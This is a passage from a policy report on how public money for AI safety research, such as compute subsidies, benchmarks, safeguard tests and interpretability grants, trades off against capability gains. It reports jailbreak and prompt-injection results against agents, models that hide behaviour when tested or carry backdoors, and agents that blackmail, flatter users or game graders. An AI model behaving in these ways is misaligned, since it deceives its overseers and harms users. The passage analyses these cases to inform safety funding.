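A subsidy for one developer can also reduce safety. If *θ* is not too low, a small subsidy raises the performance of the recipient's system faster than its safety, and rivals may neglect safety to keep up. A huge subsidy has the opposite effect, because rivals can no longer compete and the recipient can spend its cheap compute on safety instead of performance. With a large enough subsidy, the chance of a safe outcome approaches 100%. This assumes that the prize for winning is fixed. A company that wanted a stronger system for its own sake might keep improving performance even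 without rivals.

Few governments could afford a subsidy that large, so it matters who receives it. In one of the paper's examples, one developer gets twice as much performance as its rival from the same compute, and the government can halve the price of compute for either. When strong systems are fairly hard to make safe, subsidizing the leader is better than subsidizing the laggard. The leader then faces less pressure and can put more effort into safety, whereas a subsidy for the laggard makes the race closer. When safety is very hard to achieve, subsidizing neither is best.

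The ranking can reverse when *θ* is low and either developer could cause a disaster. Both developers are then willing to invest in safety, but a subsidy that widens the leader's advantage pushes the laggard to cut corners, so subsidizing the laggard is better.

In the model, a government that subsidizes the more careful of two developers often reduces safety if they differ only somewhat in how much they care about it, because the less careful one takes more risks to catch up. The model supports such a subsidy only in extreme cases, such as when the rival thinks that safety is trivially easy and only the winner can cause a disaster.

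These results are patterns found by solving the model for many combinations of values, and the paper does not prove them mathematically. Developers in the model also can't join or leave the race, although in practice cheap public compute might encourage new ones to join.

### How far the model applies to universities

Universities don't race to build the strongest system, so giving them cheap compute doesn't directly pressure companies to skimp on safety. They affect the race mostly through what they publish. In the model, a published safety method raises *A* for every developer, and a published training method raises *B*.

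If developers keep their spending the same, the odds of safety are proportional to *A* / *B*^*θ*. With *θ* = 2, a training method that raises *B* by 10% lowers the odds of safety by about 17%. A safety method that raises *A* by 10% increases the odds by 10%, before any risk compensation. The price of university compute therefore matters much less than which research it supports.

The model is more relevant to companies that use public compute. NAIRR supports startups and small businesses, and the UK resource also serves industry. A developer with most of a European gigafactory might be in the race, unlike a startup with a few hundred chips. That developer would probably be a laggard, and in the model it is usually a mistake to help a laggard. Governments may have other good reasons to help, such as relying less on foreign suppliers, but they should not count the subsidy as spending on safety.

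### Ways of giving access

NAIRR mostly uses open allocation, in which any suitable AI project can compete for time. This supports ideas that officials would not have thought to ask for, but safety gets only as much emphasis as applicants give it. The published criteria cover fit with the pilot's focus areas, readiness, feasibility, need and the team's experience, so reviewers have no reason to reject a project because of capability spillover.

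An agency could instead reserve a share of computing time for safety research. Reserving 20% of NAIRR's H100-generation chips would provide about 2.4 million chip-hours a year if the chips ran all the time, enough for 48 awards of the size NYU Tandon announced. Safety researchers would have won some of that time in open competition, so the net gain would be smaller. If they already receive 15%, reserving 20% adds five percentage points. NAIRR's first round also shows that reviewers need a strict definition of safety research, or a wide range of useful science will count as safety.

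According to Jensen's plain-language summary, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, discounts for companies that pass a safety audit are probably much better than changing the price for everyone. These discounts reward safety, whereas ordinary cheap compute helps safe and unsafe developers equally. A discount works only if it is worth more than the performance a developer gives up to pass the audit. A discount on 1,000 chips would mean little to a company with a million, but it might persuade a startup, and gigafactories could offer much more. Audits of whole organizations make less sense for universities. A university project could instead agree to an outside review before publishing a method that might strengthen the leading models.

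A fourth option is to provide access to existing models instead of raw compute. The Centre for the Governance of AI proposed in 2022 that public funds for compute should provide access to models that developers have already trained. Researchers could then study models they could not afford to train themselves. CSET calculated that training GPT-4 would have taken 64 days using all of NAIRR's original capacity. Running thousands of test questions through the finished model takes a tiny fraction of that compute.

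For research on how AI systems behave, model access probably gives safety the largest advantage over capabilities per dollar, because it lets researchers test the systems people use without helping to train stronger ones. It is much less useful for studying why those systems behave as they do, because companies usually show outsiders only a model's answers and not its internal workings. Companies can also withdraw access or change the terms. A sensible programme would therefore combine model access with a reserved share of raw compute for experiments on open models, whose internal workings researchers can examine.

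### The $152 million open-model project

NSF is paying for such models directly. In 2025 it announced the Open Multimodal AI Infrastructure to Accelerate Science project, with $75 million from NSF and $77 million from Nvidia. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, leads the project, which NSF says will develop "fully open" models for fields such as biology and materials science.

The project is a good test of the arithmetic because its results could serve both safety and capabilities. If the whole $152 million counted as ordinary capability spending in one year, it would bring AI progress forward by about 32 hours using the narrow 2026 figures, or under two hours using the broad ones. The project has too little money to compete with the leading labs, and its focus on science should make its models less useful to companies selling general assistants.

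The effect on safety depends on what researchers do with the models. Companies already release some downloadable models, but they often keep the training data private. If outsiders can also see the data and the training code, they can trace a dangerous behaviour to its source, change the training and check whether the behaviour disappears. If 10% of the project's results serve safety and 90% serve capabilities, the project breaks even at a spillover multiplier *m* of about 1 on the narrow figures, like the general methods grant described earlier. If 30% serve safety and 90% still serve capabilities, which is possible because some results serve both, the break-even multiplier rises to about 3.

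These limits are low, so the project is hard to justify as safety spending unless safety researchers use it heavily. Without a plan to encourage that use, it is mainly an investment in science. NSF could encourage it cheaply by setting aside 5% of its contribution, or $3.75 million, to pay for outside safety experiments and for saving copies of the models at different stages of training.

The formula also leaves out the danger of releasing a model that anyone can download and retrain. This danger may be small for a materials model, but before releasing a biology model, the project should test whether it could help somebody make a pathogen more dangerous.

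The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommends building a lasting NAIRR. It also recommends that NSF and other agencies prioritize interpretability, robustness and keeping AI systems under human control, according to the House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026). Reserving a share of NAIRR's computing power for these three areas of safety research would serve both recommendations.

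### When AI does more of the research

Automated research could make public compute much more important for safety. Until recently, a safety group mainly needed money for salaries, plus some compute for experiments. As AI agents take over coding, experiments and analysis, the group also needs compute to run the agents.

In an example with invented numbers, a safety project takes 1,000 hours of work at $75 an hour and $20,000 of compute for experiments, so it costs $95,000, of which compute is 21%. If AI agents did 900 of those hours, using $10 of compute an hour, the project would cost $36,500, of which compute would be 79%.

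If a public programme supplied all the compute free, a $1 million grant would pay for 13 of the original projects but 133 of the automated ones. Replacing staff time with compute also eases the shortage of competent people that limits how fast a small field can grow. Jensen and colleagues point out that developers can adjust their use of compute more easily than their research staff. Gan's allocation model is based on the assumption that half of what a lab learns about safety needs no dedicated compute, and automation could well shrink that share.

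Public programmes were designed for slower research. NAIRR can take up to three months to decide on a full proposal, and then another one to three weeks to give the team access. It now offers smaller start-up awards and decides on them within two weeks, which would suit automated research better. An agency could also give trusted safety groups a standing allocation, so their agents don't sit idle between proposals.

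Automation also helps capability research, possibly more than it helps safety research. Capability researchers often have a clear score to improve, so agents can try thousands of changes and keep the ones that raise it, but many safety questions have no such score. In the compute-price model, a larger boost to capability research would raise *β* more than *α*. With *α* = 0.5, *θ* = 0.8 and *β* = 0.5, cheaper compute improves safety because *θβ* is 0.4, which is less than *α*. If automation raises *β* to 0.7 and leaves *α* unchanged, *θβ* rises to 0.56 and cheaper compute reduces safety. Open allocation therefore becomes riskier as research is automated, which strengthens the case for a reserved share.

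Safety groups will still need people to check the agents' work, because a flawed safety result could persuade a company to release a dangerous system. If checking and supervision took 500 hours per project instead of 100, the $1 million grant would pay for only 27 projects, even if compute were free. An agency that gives safety researchers more chips should also pay for staff and tools to check the results.

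## Benchmarks and evaluations

Benchmarks are among the cheaper tools for checking AI research. They let people compare different teams' systems and give developers a target. A team that expects customers and rivals to judge its next model by a benchmark has a reason to raise the model's score, and may spend far more doing so than the benchmark cost to make.

A benchmark for a safety problem can direct much more money to that problem than the benchmark itself costs. Suppose a $5 million benchmark leads companies to move $50 million a year from capability research to the problem it measures. On the narrow 2026 figures, the two sums together would add about 1.3% to a year's safety research, 11 times what the $5 million would add alone, and the shift would take about 0.1% from capability research. But if developers can raise the score just by training a larger model, the benchmark will mostly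 reward capability research, even though it is labeled a safety benchmark.

### Shared tests in speech, translation and search

Until the mid-1980s, speech recognition laboratories mostly tested their programs on their own recordings, so nobody could tell whose methods worked best. DARPA then began funding speech research on a new plan, with the programme manager Charles Wayne as its main champion. Every team received the same training recordings. The US government's measurement laboratory, now the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), supplied fresh recordings for each test and scored everybody's results by the same rule:

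word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + inserted words) / words actually spoken

If a program gets six words wrong, misses three and inserts one in a passage of 100 words, its error rate is 10%.

The early tests used sentences read aloud, with a vocabulary of about 1,000 words. As programs mastered one task, DARPA and NIST added harder ones, including news broadcasts and telephone conversations. On news broadcasts, the best error rate fell from about 27% in 1996 to about 14% in 1998, although the recordings changed from year to year. Researchers kept using the recordings from NIST's 2000 telephone test, which allows a longer comparison. The best error rate on the most quoted part of that test was about 19% in 2000. Microsoft reached 5.9% in 2016, about the same as professional transcribers, and 5.1% in 2017.

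Machine translation developed in a similar way. In the early 2000s NIST began testing Arabic and Chinese translation programs for DARPA. It scored them with BLEU, a measure from IBM that counts how many short runs of words a translation shares with human translations of the same text. Google entered in 2005 and came first in both languages, scoring 0.51 out of 1 for Arabic against 0.47 for the runner-up. A year later it offered its own Arabic translation system to the public.

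All of this advanced capabilities, and almost none of it was safety research. It is harder to say how much the tests themselves contributed, because computers also got faster, data became more plentiful and neural networks replaced older methods. In a 2010 study, the research institute RTI International tried to estimate the contribution of the Text Retrieval Conference, a series of search tests that NIST has run since 1992. The study credited the conference with about a third of the improvement in web search engines between 1999 and 2009, and estimated benefits of $3.35 to $5.07 for each dollar invested. It relied heavily on the opinions of people in the field, who may overrate a programme that helped them. But even a much smaller share would be a large effect for a programme that cost a few million dollars a year.

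NIST has also used shared tests to find faults. In 2019 its researchers tested 189 face recognition algorithms and found that many were 10 to 100 times more likely to confuse two people from some demographic groups than two people from others. Developers had been competing on overall accuracy, which hid this gap. It was much smaller for some of the most accurate algorithms, so a police force or an airport could use the results to choose a better one.

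### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a recent example of how fast scores can now rise. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit, launched it in March 2026 as a collection of small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to discover what the controls do, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. People can solve all the games. The best AI model at launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%, according to Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*. The next models scored lower, with GPT-5.5 at 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 at 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

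In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard ARC-AGI-3 setup, in which a model chooses which notes to carry forward as it plays (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 70.3% (Mowshowitz 2026, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*). Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* gives 79% for Claude Fable 5.2.

This is strong evidence of fast progress but weak evidence that the benchmark caused it. The same models were also improving at mathematics, programming and much else. Every developer could try for a high score, but only a few came close to one. ARC Prize lists scores of 10.05% for xAI's Grok 4.7 in September and 5.81% for DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash in October. The leading labs' general advantage probably explains more of the rise than the benchmark does, although some labs may also have tried harder than others.

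Part of the rise came from the test setup. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% without software that preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and 99.9% with it. With the software, it also needed fewer moves than the median human on 96% of levels. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had solved long-standing problems in mathematics but did badly on the games. OpenAI found that enabling two settings tripled the model's score (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026).

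OpenAI's investigation shows that the benchmark influenced what a company worked on, and entries for the foundation's prizes show similar influence. The prizes are meant to encourage new ideas and reward open-source solutions, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1*. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard with an open-source model running on a single graphics card. To fit the model onto the card, Frieder removed parts of it and stored many of its remaining numbers in three bits each. Such techniques make large models cheaper to run for any purpose, so a prize for playing games can have spillover into AI development generally.

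A public funder could estimate part of the effect of giving developers a target by writing two similar tests, publishing one and keeping the other secret. If scores then rose faster on the published test, the difference would show how much developers had tuned their systems to it. This method would miss any general advance that the benchmark inspired, because that would raise both scores.

### A method for checking safety benchmarks

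If developers will work to raise a score, the funder needs to know how they are likely to do it. *Safetywashing*, the 2024 study discussed earlier, offers a way to find out. Its title refers to presenting capability improvements as safety progress.

The method starts with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each capability benchmark. The researchers rescale every column to an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no benchmark counts for more because its scores are more spread out. They then find the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of the columns that separates the models as widely as possible. (The squares of the weights must add up to 1.) Each model's value on this component is its capabilities score. If *B* is the rescaled table and *w* the list of weights, then

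capabilities scores = *B* × *w*

The last step is to rank the models by capabilities score and again by their scores on a safety benchmark, arranged so that higher always means safer. The researchers compare the two rankings with Spearman's correlation. If *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks, *n* is the number of models and there are no ties, the correlation is

*ρ* = 1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) / (*n* × (*n*² − 1))

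A value of 1 means the rankings are identical, −1 means one is the reverse of the other, and 0 means they are unrelated.

Here is an example with four invented models and two capability benchmarks. When there are only two benchmarks and they broadly agree, each gets a weight of 1/√2.

| Model | Maths | Knowledge | Capabilities score | Truthfulness | Resisting jailbreaks | Lacking weapons knowledge |
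|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 30 | −1.70 | 35 | 60 | 75 |
| B | 40 | 50 | −0.32 | 50 | 80 | 60 |
| C | 60 | 40 | −0.06 | 45 | 50 | 55 |
| D | 80 | 80 | 2.08 | 70 | 70 | 30 |

Model A's maths score is 1.34 standard deviations below average and its knowledge score is 1.07 below, so its capabilities score is (−1.34 − 1.07)/√2, or −1.70. The truthfulness ranking matches the capabilities ranking except that B and C swap places. The squared rank differences therefore sum to 2, and the rank correlation *ρ* is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. For resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, *ρ* is 0. For lacking weapons knowledge it is −1, because weapons knowledge increases with every step up the capabilities ranking.

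A developer could expect to raise the truthfulness score by training a stronger model, which it wants to do anyway. Making the model resist jailbreaks would take other work. However, four models are far too few to draw a conclusion from. If the rankings were random, a correlation of at least 0.8, positive or negative, would still occur a third of the time.

### What the 2024 study found

The researchers applied this method to 26 chat models, using 12 capability benchmarks, and separately to 27 base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. The first component accounted for about 71% of the variation among the chat models and 78% among the base models. They compared the resulting scores with about 30 safety benchmarks and concluded that around half were closely tied to general capabilities and training compute.

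The table gives results for chat models. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.675 with one another, and the researchers counted correlations below 0.4 as low.

| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, for research on supervising stronger AI | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
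| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
| HarmBench | Resisting human-written jailbreaks | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding ruthless behaviour in text adventures | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

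Stronger models were better at recognizing moral norms but also more inclined to flatter the user. *Safetywashing* warns against treating this gap between moral knowledge and behavior as a general rule, because plausible arguments about what a benchmark measures often proved wrong when the researchers checked them.

A benchmark's scoring rule can matter as much as its subject. Calibration is how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. A common measure, the Brier score, is the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. If one model always states 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time, while another always states 90% and is right 90% of the time, both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0.24 and 0.09. The second model scores better only because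 it is right more often. Across chat models, the Brier score on a large knowledge test had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while a measure of calibration alone had a correlation of 0.20. A grant for better calibration should use a measure of calibration alone.

### Later checks

These openly available models date from 2024 or earlier and are much weaker than today's, so the coefficients are out of date, though the broad finding has held up better.

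In the largest later check, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 17 capability and 39 safety benchmarks. They dropped eight benchmarks that could not separate the models or had formatting problems. They then tested whether benchmarks meant to measure the same thing rank models alike, rather than calculating one capabilities score. Capability benchmarks generally did, but safety benchmarks often did not, even when they shared a label such as bias or refusal. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to capability benchmarks than to one another, although stronger models scored worse on privacy and unsafe behaviour. The findings were similar for models released before and after October 2024.

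BBQ, one of the misleading benchmarks, asks questions about people in ambiguous situations, where the right answer is often that there isn't enough information. A biased model may get this wrong, but so may an unbiased model that reasons badly. BBQ's accuracy score correlated more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, yet it is often the only bias result that companies report for a new model.

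Small samples can also mislead. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) audited four benchmarks for AI agents. Across seven models, higher scores on one benchmark seemed to go with lower scores on another (a correlation of −0.64), but across 18 models the correlation was 0.02. One of the two, R-Judge, tests whether a model can identify unsafe behaviour in records of what agents did. About 53% of the records are unsafe, and the main score gives no direct credit for recognizing a safe one. A program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.69, which is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models.

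### What a correlation can tell a funder

A property can be important even if it correlates highly with capabilities. A model that gives false medical advice can kill somebody, even if next year's model will give better advice. A grant to improve such a property mostly brings forward gains that would come with larger models anyway, but the earlier gains may still be worthwhile if people already rely on the systems.

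The calculation also compares different models, while grant recipients usually try to change one. Researchers might make a model more truthful without making it more capable, and the high correlation for TruthfulQA would not count against them. But TruthfulQA would be a poor test of their work unless they compared the same model before and after. *Safetywashing* acknowledges this but expects researchers to abandon rules requiring such comparisons once a benchmark becomes popular, as they did in some earlier research on robustness. A funder can be stricter, because it can withhold the last payment until it receives the comparison.

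A low correlation does not show that a benchmark is good, since a test that scored models by tossing coins would have a correlation of about zero.

Training can change the correlations too. Resistance to human-written jailbreaks had a correlation of −0.79 with capabilities among base models, meaning stronger models tended to be easier to misuse, but only −0.31 among chat models. Assistant training probably weakened the correlation, because developers teach chat models to refuse harmful requests. A funder who relied on an old correlation could pay for work that companies now do routinely, or neglect a problem that a new training method has brought back.

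Negative correlations between capability and safety scores are the most useful guide to where public money could help, because they point to problems that grow as models improve. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports preliminary evidence from several independent benchmarks that more capable agents are easier to attack or misbehave more on their own. Agents also recognize that an action is unsafe and take it anyway. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.44 between scores on two knowledge tests and how well models avoided blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. These results don't show how much harm the behaviour would do in the real world. Funders can use the correlations to see where extra money would be redundant, but they still have to judge which of the remaining problems are dangerous.

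These checks matter for grants because researchers have a reason to describe capability work as safety work when a funder is funding safety. NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme excludes work that helps safety only through better performance. The checks also take little computing time. Desai and colleagues used about 1,050 hours on a recent Nvidia chip, roughly 2% of the computing time in the New York University award mentioned earlier, and published their data so that others can test new benchmarks against it.

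*Measuring what matters* (2025), a review of 445 language model benchmarks led by Oxford researchers, found that many lack clear definitions of the broad ideas they are meant to measure, such as reasoning or harmlessness. Only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. On a test of 100 questions, a score of 80% has a standard error of four percentage points, so a five-point lead could easily be luck. An agency that pays for a benchmark should also pay for enough questions, a clear definition of what they measure, and someone to check that the scores reflect that definition.

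### Testing for dangerous abilities

Some tests measure whether a model could help somebody cause serious harm, for example by designing a pathogen or breaking into a computer network. The UK's AI Security Institute and NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the US both run such tests. The British institute has a budget of about £66 million a year, while Congress allowed the American center up to $10 million for fiscal 2024. Both began as AI safety institutes and changed their names in 2025. In late 2024 they jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release.

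*Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) found that models completed about half of the British institute's apprentice-level hacking tasks in 2025, up from about a tenth in early 2024. A government can use that result to warn hospitals, and a company can use it to decide which safeguards a model needs.

Much of the work on testing models for dangerous knowledge would not happen without public funding. Governments know things about weapons that they cannot share with a university, and a company has little reason to publish proof that its product is dangerous. But a model's dangerous knowledge correlates so closely with its general capability that a multiple-choice test of it may add little to what other benchmarks already show. Public money would be more useful for expensive tests that measure what people can accomplish with a model's help.

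Tests of dangerous capabilities carry an unusual risk because developers could use them as targets for improvement. Few companies would advertise a high score on biological weapons, but several would like to sell a model that is good at finding faults in software, and they could train it on a published set of hacking tasks with automatic scoring. A public institute should therefore keep most of its tasks private and publish the results.

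### Testing safeguards

Other tests measure whether safeguards work under attack. The UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak, a method that works across many harmful requests, in every system it had tested by late 2025. It also found that safeguards can improve. Its experts needed ten minutes to find such a jailbreak for biological misuse in one model, and more than seven hours in a model released six months later.

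The American institute showed that a fixed benchmark can make an AI agent look more secure than it is. In January 2025 it reported on attacks that hide instructions in the emails or files an agent reads, which it tested using AgentDojo, one of the benchmarks that Wang and colleagues later audited. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, but new attacks designed for the model being tested succeeded 81% of the time.

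These tests offer a funder the best balance of safety and capabilities of any discussed here. Making a model larger does not reliably raise the score, and a company that tries to raise it has to make its product harder to misuse. Some spillover remains because customers will trust an agent with more tasks if strangers can't hijack it, and the company may then sell a bolder product, as in the two-firm example.

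The score also has to distinguish cautious models from ones that are simply not useful. Desai and colleagues found that models that refuse more harmful requests tend to refuse more harmless ones too, so a funder should pay for tests of both together. AgentHarm, which the British institute helped create, measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, and its main score doesn't distinguish refusing from failing. Llama 3.1 8B scored as the safest of the 18 models in Wang and colleagues' comparison, though it was one of the weakest. Even so, after adjusting for general knowledge, AgentHarm scores had a correlation of 0.72 with results on a separate jailbreak test, which is good evidence that the benchmark measures willingness to help with harm.

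A public tester needs independence from the companies it tests and from politicians who want those companies to succeed. In September 2025 the American institute reported that a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models. The difference may well be real, but the institute belongs to the Commerce Department, which promotes American industry. Outsiders could trust the comparison more if they could repeat it, so the institute should publish at least a sample of the requests and the scoring rule.

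### Testing general skill

Benchmarks of general skill, such as ARC-AGI-3, have the weakest case for safety funding. AI companies already pay for many of them, and a new mathematics or programming benchmark gives developers another way to find out which training methods work. High scores are also weak evidence of safety. GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with an adapted setup, but Mowshowitz considers it misaligned. He describes a model that solves extremely hard problems and is good at pleasing an AI grader, but often misjudges what the user wants.

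Governments need to know how fast capabilities are growing, because safety rules and emergency plans take time to prepare. An institute could measure this without giving developers much of a target to optimize for by writing a few hundred tasks, keeping them secret, running each new model on them and publishing only the trend. It should test each model with both a standard setup and the best one available for that model, because the standard setup alone can understate what a model can do. In September 2026, it would have put GPT-6 Astra at 62.7% on games the model could already play almost perfectly.

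## Interpretability research

A model may pass a safety test because it is safe, or because it detected the test and behaved well in response. Its answers alone are often not enough to tell which, so interpretability researchers look for the explanation inside the model. Their work received only about 2% of the AI funding from NSF's computing directorate between 2018 and 2022, but AI companies now use their methods on new models. Engineers have also used some of their findings to design faster models.

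### What researchers do to a model

A language model turns each token of text into a long list of numbers, called activations, and updates them at each layer before predicting the next token. Researchers can read every activation, but a single one usually helps represent many unrelated concepts.

The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier that learns to tell two kinds of activations apart, such as those behind honest and dishonest answers. Another tool, the sparse autoencoder, splits activations into many separate features without labelled examples. Neither proves that the model uses what the tool finds. To check, researchers change the activations and see whether the model's answer changes.

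Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give the example of a medical chatbot that tells a patient who fainted to go to hospital, then backs down when the patient objects. Researchers feed the model pairs of texts, one standing firm and one giving in, and average the differences between their activations. If the activations were only two numbers long, with (3, 1) for standing firm and (1, 2) for giving in, the difference *v* would be (2, −1). They then add it while the model is answering:

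new activations = old activations + *α* × *v*

A larger *α* pushes the model harder towards standing firm, but Barez and colleagues warn that this kind of steering often works less well on tasks that differ from the examples.

For safety, an auditor could use these methods to find a model's hidden objective, or to check whether training removed a dangerous behaviour or only taught the model to conceal it. A company could monitor a model's activations for signs of deception. The company could also edit the model to remove a backdoor, such as a secret phrase that makes the model reveal a password. Newer editing methods damage a model's other abilities much less than early ones did.

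The same knowledge can help a developer correct a product's mistakes, remove parts of a model that contribute little, or find out what one design can do that a cheaper one can't, as engineers did using a discovery called induction heads.

### From induction heads to new architectures

Most language models are Transformers, which use components called attention heads to bring in information from earlier tokens. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson et al., 2022) studies induction heads, which continue repeated patterns. If a text contains "The cat sat on the mat" and later "The cat", an induction head finds the token that followed "cat" the first time and makes that token, "sat", more likely to come next. This works even for an invented name that was not in the training data.

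Olsson and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, argued that induction heads play a major part in how models learn a task from examples in a prompt. Later work supports this, at least for small models. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the effect of switching off every induction head in three models. When predicting artificial sequences, the models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, and the one with 3 billion did much worse but stayed above chance. Switching off the same number of other heads made little difference.

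In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) tried to improve state space models, which carry a running summary of the text forward. A Transformer compares every token with every other, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work of comparison. In a state space model, the work only slightly more than doubles. But state space models were worse at language than Transformers, and the researchers used two toy tasks to find out why.

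The first task is to recall which token followed a special marker. In the second, called associative recall, the model reads pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3" and must answer "2" when "a" appears again. Existing state space models did badly, which suggested they had trouble remembering a token after a particular event and comparing tokens that were far apart. Fu and colleagues designed a layer called H3 to do both. The table shows the results, including perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token in real text (lower is better).

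| Design | Marker task, % correct | Associative recall, % correct | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| S4D (state space) | 35.6 | 86.0 | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8 | 78.0 | 24.0 |
| H3 | 100 | 99.8 | 21.0 |
| Transformer | 100 | 100 | 20.6 |
| Gated State Spaces with two attention layers | not given | not given | 19.8 |
| H3 with two attention layers | not given | not given | 19.6 |

H3 alone closed most of the gap with the Transformer. Gated State Spaces did very poorly on the marker task, but with two ordinary attention layers it came within 0.2 of the H3 hybrid (last two rows). The abilities that H3 adds seem to matter much less once a model has a little attention.

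The H3 hybrid also generated text up to 2.4 times as fast as a Transformer of similar size, but any state space model has that kind of advantage. Fu and colleagues took only a pair of tests from interpretability, along with a reason to think the tests mattered. Even the tests were only partly new, since *Zoology* (2023) traces associative recall to psychological models and neural network research from 1969 onwards.

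In *Hyena Hierarchy*, Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023) made the tasks longer and harder and used them to design another replacement for attention. They report matching a Transformer's quality with 20% less training compute. In their comparison at 355 million parameters, Hyena reached a perplexity of 9.2 against the Transformer's 9.1, with about 18% less compute. It was 100 times as fast as optimized attention on texts of 64,000 tokens but no faster on short ones. Designs also ranked in the same order on the toy tasks as on real text. That could be a more valuable spillover than Hyena itself, because engineers can use the toy tasks to reject bad designs before paying for a large training run.

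Both teams acknowledge support from NSF, the National Institutes of Health and military research offices. A private company had made the safety discovery, and public grants helped pay for the capability research that used it.

### What later systems owe to it

H3 is an ancestor of *Mamba* (2023), a state space design that Tri Dao, one of H3's lead authors, developed with Albert Gu. They also tested it on the induction task, which it solved perfectly. But another experiment suggests that H3 was not the main source of Mamba's success. On a task of copying selected tokens, nearly all of the gain came from Mamba's new inner layer, which retains information selectively. Replacing an older inner layer with the new one raised the score from 57.0% to 99.7% in a model with H3's overall structure, and from 56.4% to 99.8% in one with Mamba's.

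Mamba's descendants are in use today. Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), which combines Mamba with attention, processes up to 3.3 times as much text per second as similar open models. The much larger *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) has 550 billion parameters and is five times as fast as other leading open models at about the same accuracy. Other techniques contribute to these speeds, including activating only a tenth of Ultra's parameters at a time. Hyena's best-known descendants are the Evo models, which biologists use to analyse and design DNA.

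So research on induction heads did contribute to widely used systems, though probably not much. Engineers already wanted a more efficient alternative to attention and could test candidates on associative recall. Without the work of Olsson and colleagues, they might have taken some months longer to see what their designs lacked.

A less famous finding may be a stronger case of interpretability research advancing capabilities. Many attention heads put most of their weight on the first token, apparently because the standard design forces them to put it somewhere. Christopher Potts of Stanford, in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, credits studies of these "attention sinks" and related oddities with many fundamental improvements. OpenAI's open gpt-oss models, released in 2025, let a head attend to nothing. Potts counts such studies as interpretability even though they are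 often informal. A funder who defines the field that broadly should expect more spillover into capabilities than one who funds only audits.

### DARPA's explainable AI programme

DARPA's Explainable AI programme focused mainly on users, aiming to help them understand AI systems, trust them appropriately and manage them. *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program*, by Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, dates the planning to 2015 and the research to 2017–2021. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a set of slides by the programme's manager, Gunning (2017), lists questions a user should be able to answer, such as when the system fails and how to correct an error.

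DARPA funded eleven teams to build explainable AI systems and a twelfth to study the psychology of explanation. Some systems sorted images and other data, while others controlled simulated vehicles or robots. Oregon State University's team received $6.5 million to build its system. If the other ten system-building teams received similar amounts, DARPA spent about $70 million on the systems.

About 12,700 people took part in the experiments. They generally preferred an AI that explained its decisions, but the explanations did not always make them better at their task. Gunning and colleagues report that explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough for people to need help, and that an explanation could hinder people if it took too much effort to interpret. Explanations were most useful when the AI was wrong, especially in unusual cases.

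People can like an explanation without benefiting from it, which is a serious problem for safety because a convincing explanation can be false. Many systems of the period used heatmaps, which highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly influenced a decision. In 2018, researchers scrambled the internal settings of image models and found that some heatmap methods still produced almost the same heatmaps, which therefore could not have been describing what the models had learned.

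DARPA seems to have had a small influence on today's methods. ACM's outline of Gunning's 2019 keynote, *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, includes Network Dissection, which labels individual neurons by the images that activate them. David Bau, who led that work, later helped create ROME, an early method for finding and editing facts in a language model. The programme's practice of testing people with and without an explanation may be its more useful legacy. Interpretability researchers now test their tools in much the same way, although often with an AI agent in place of a person.

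### Whether the tools find hidden faults

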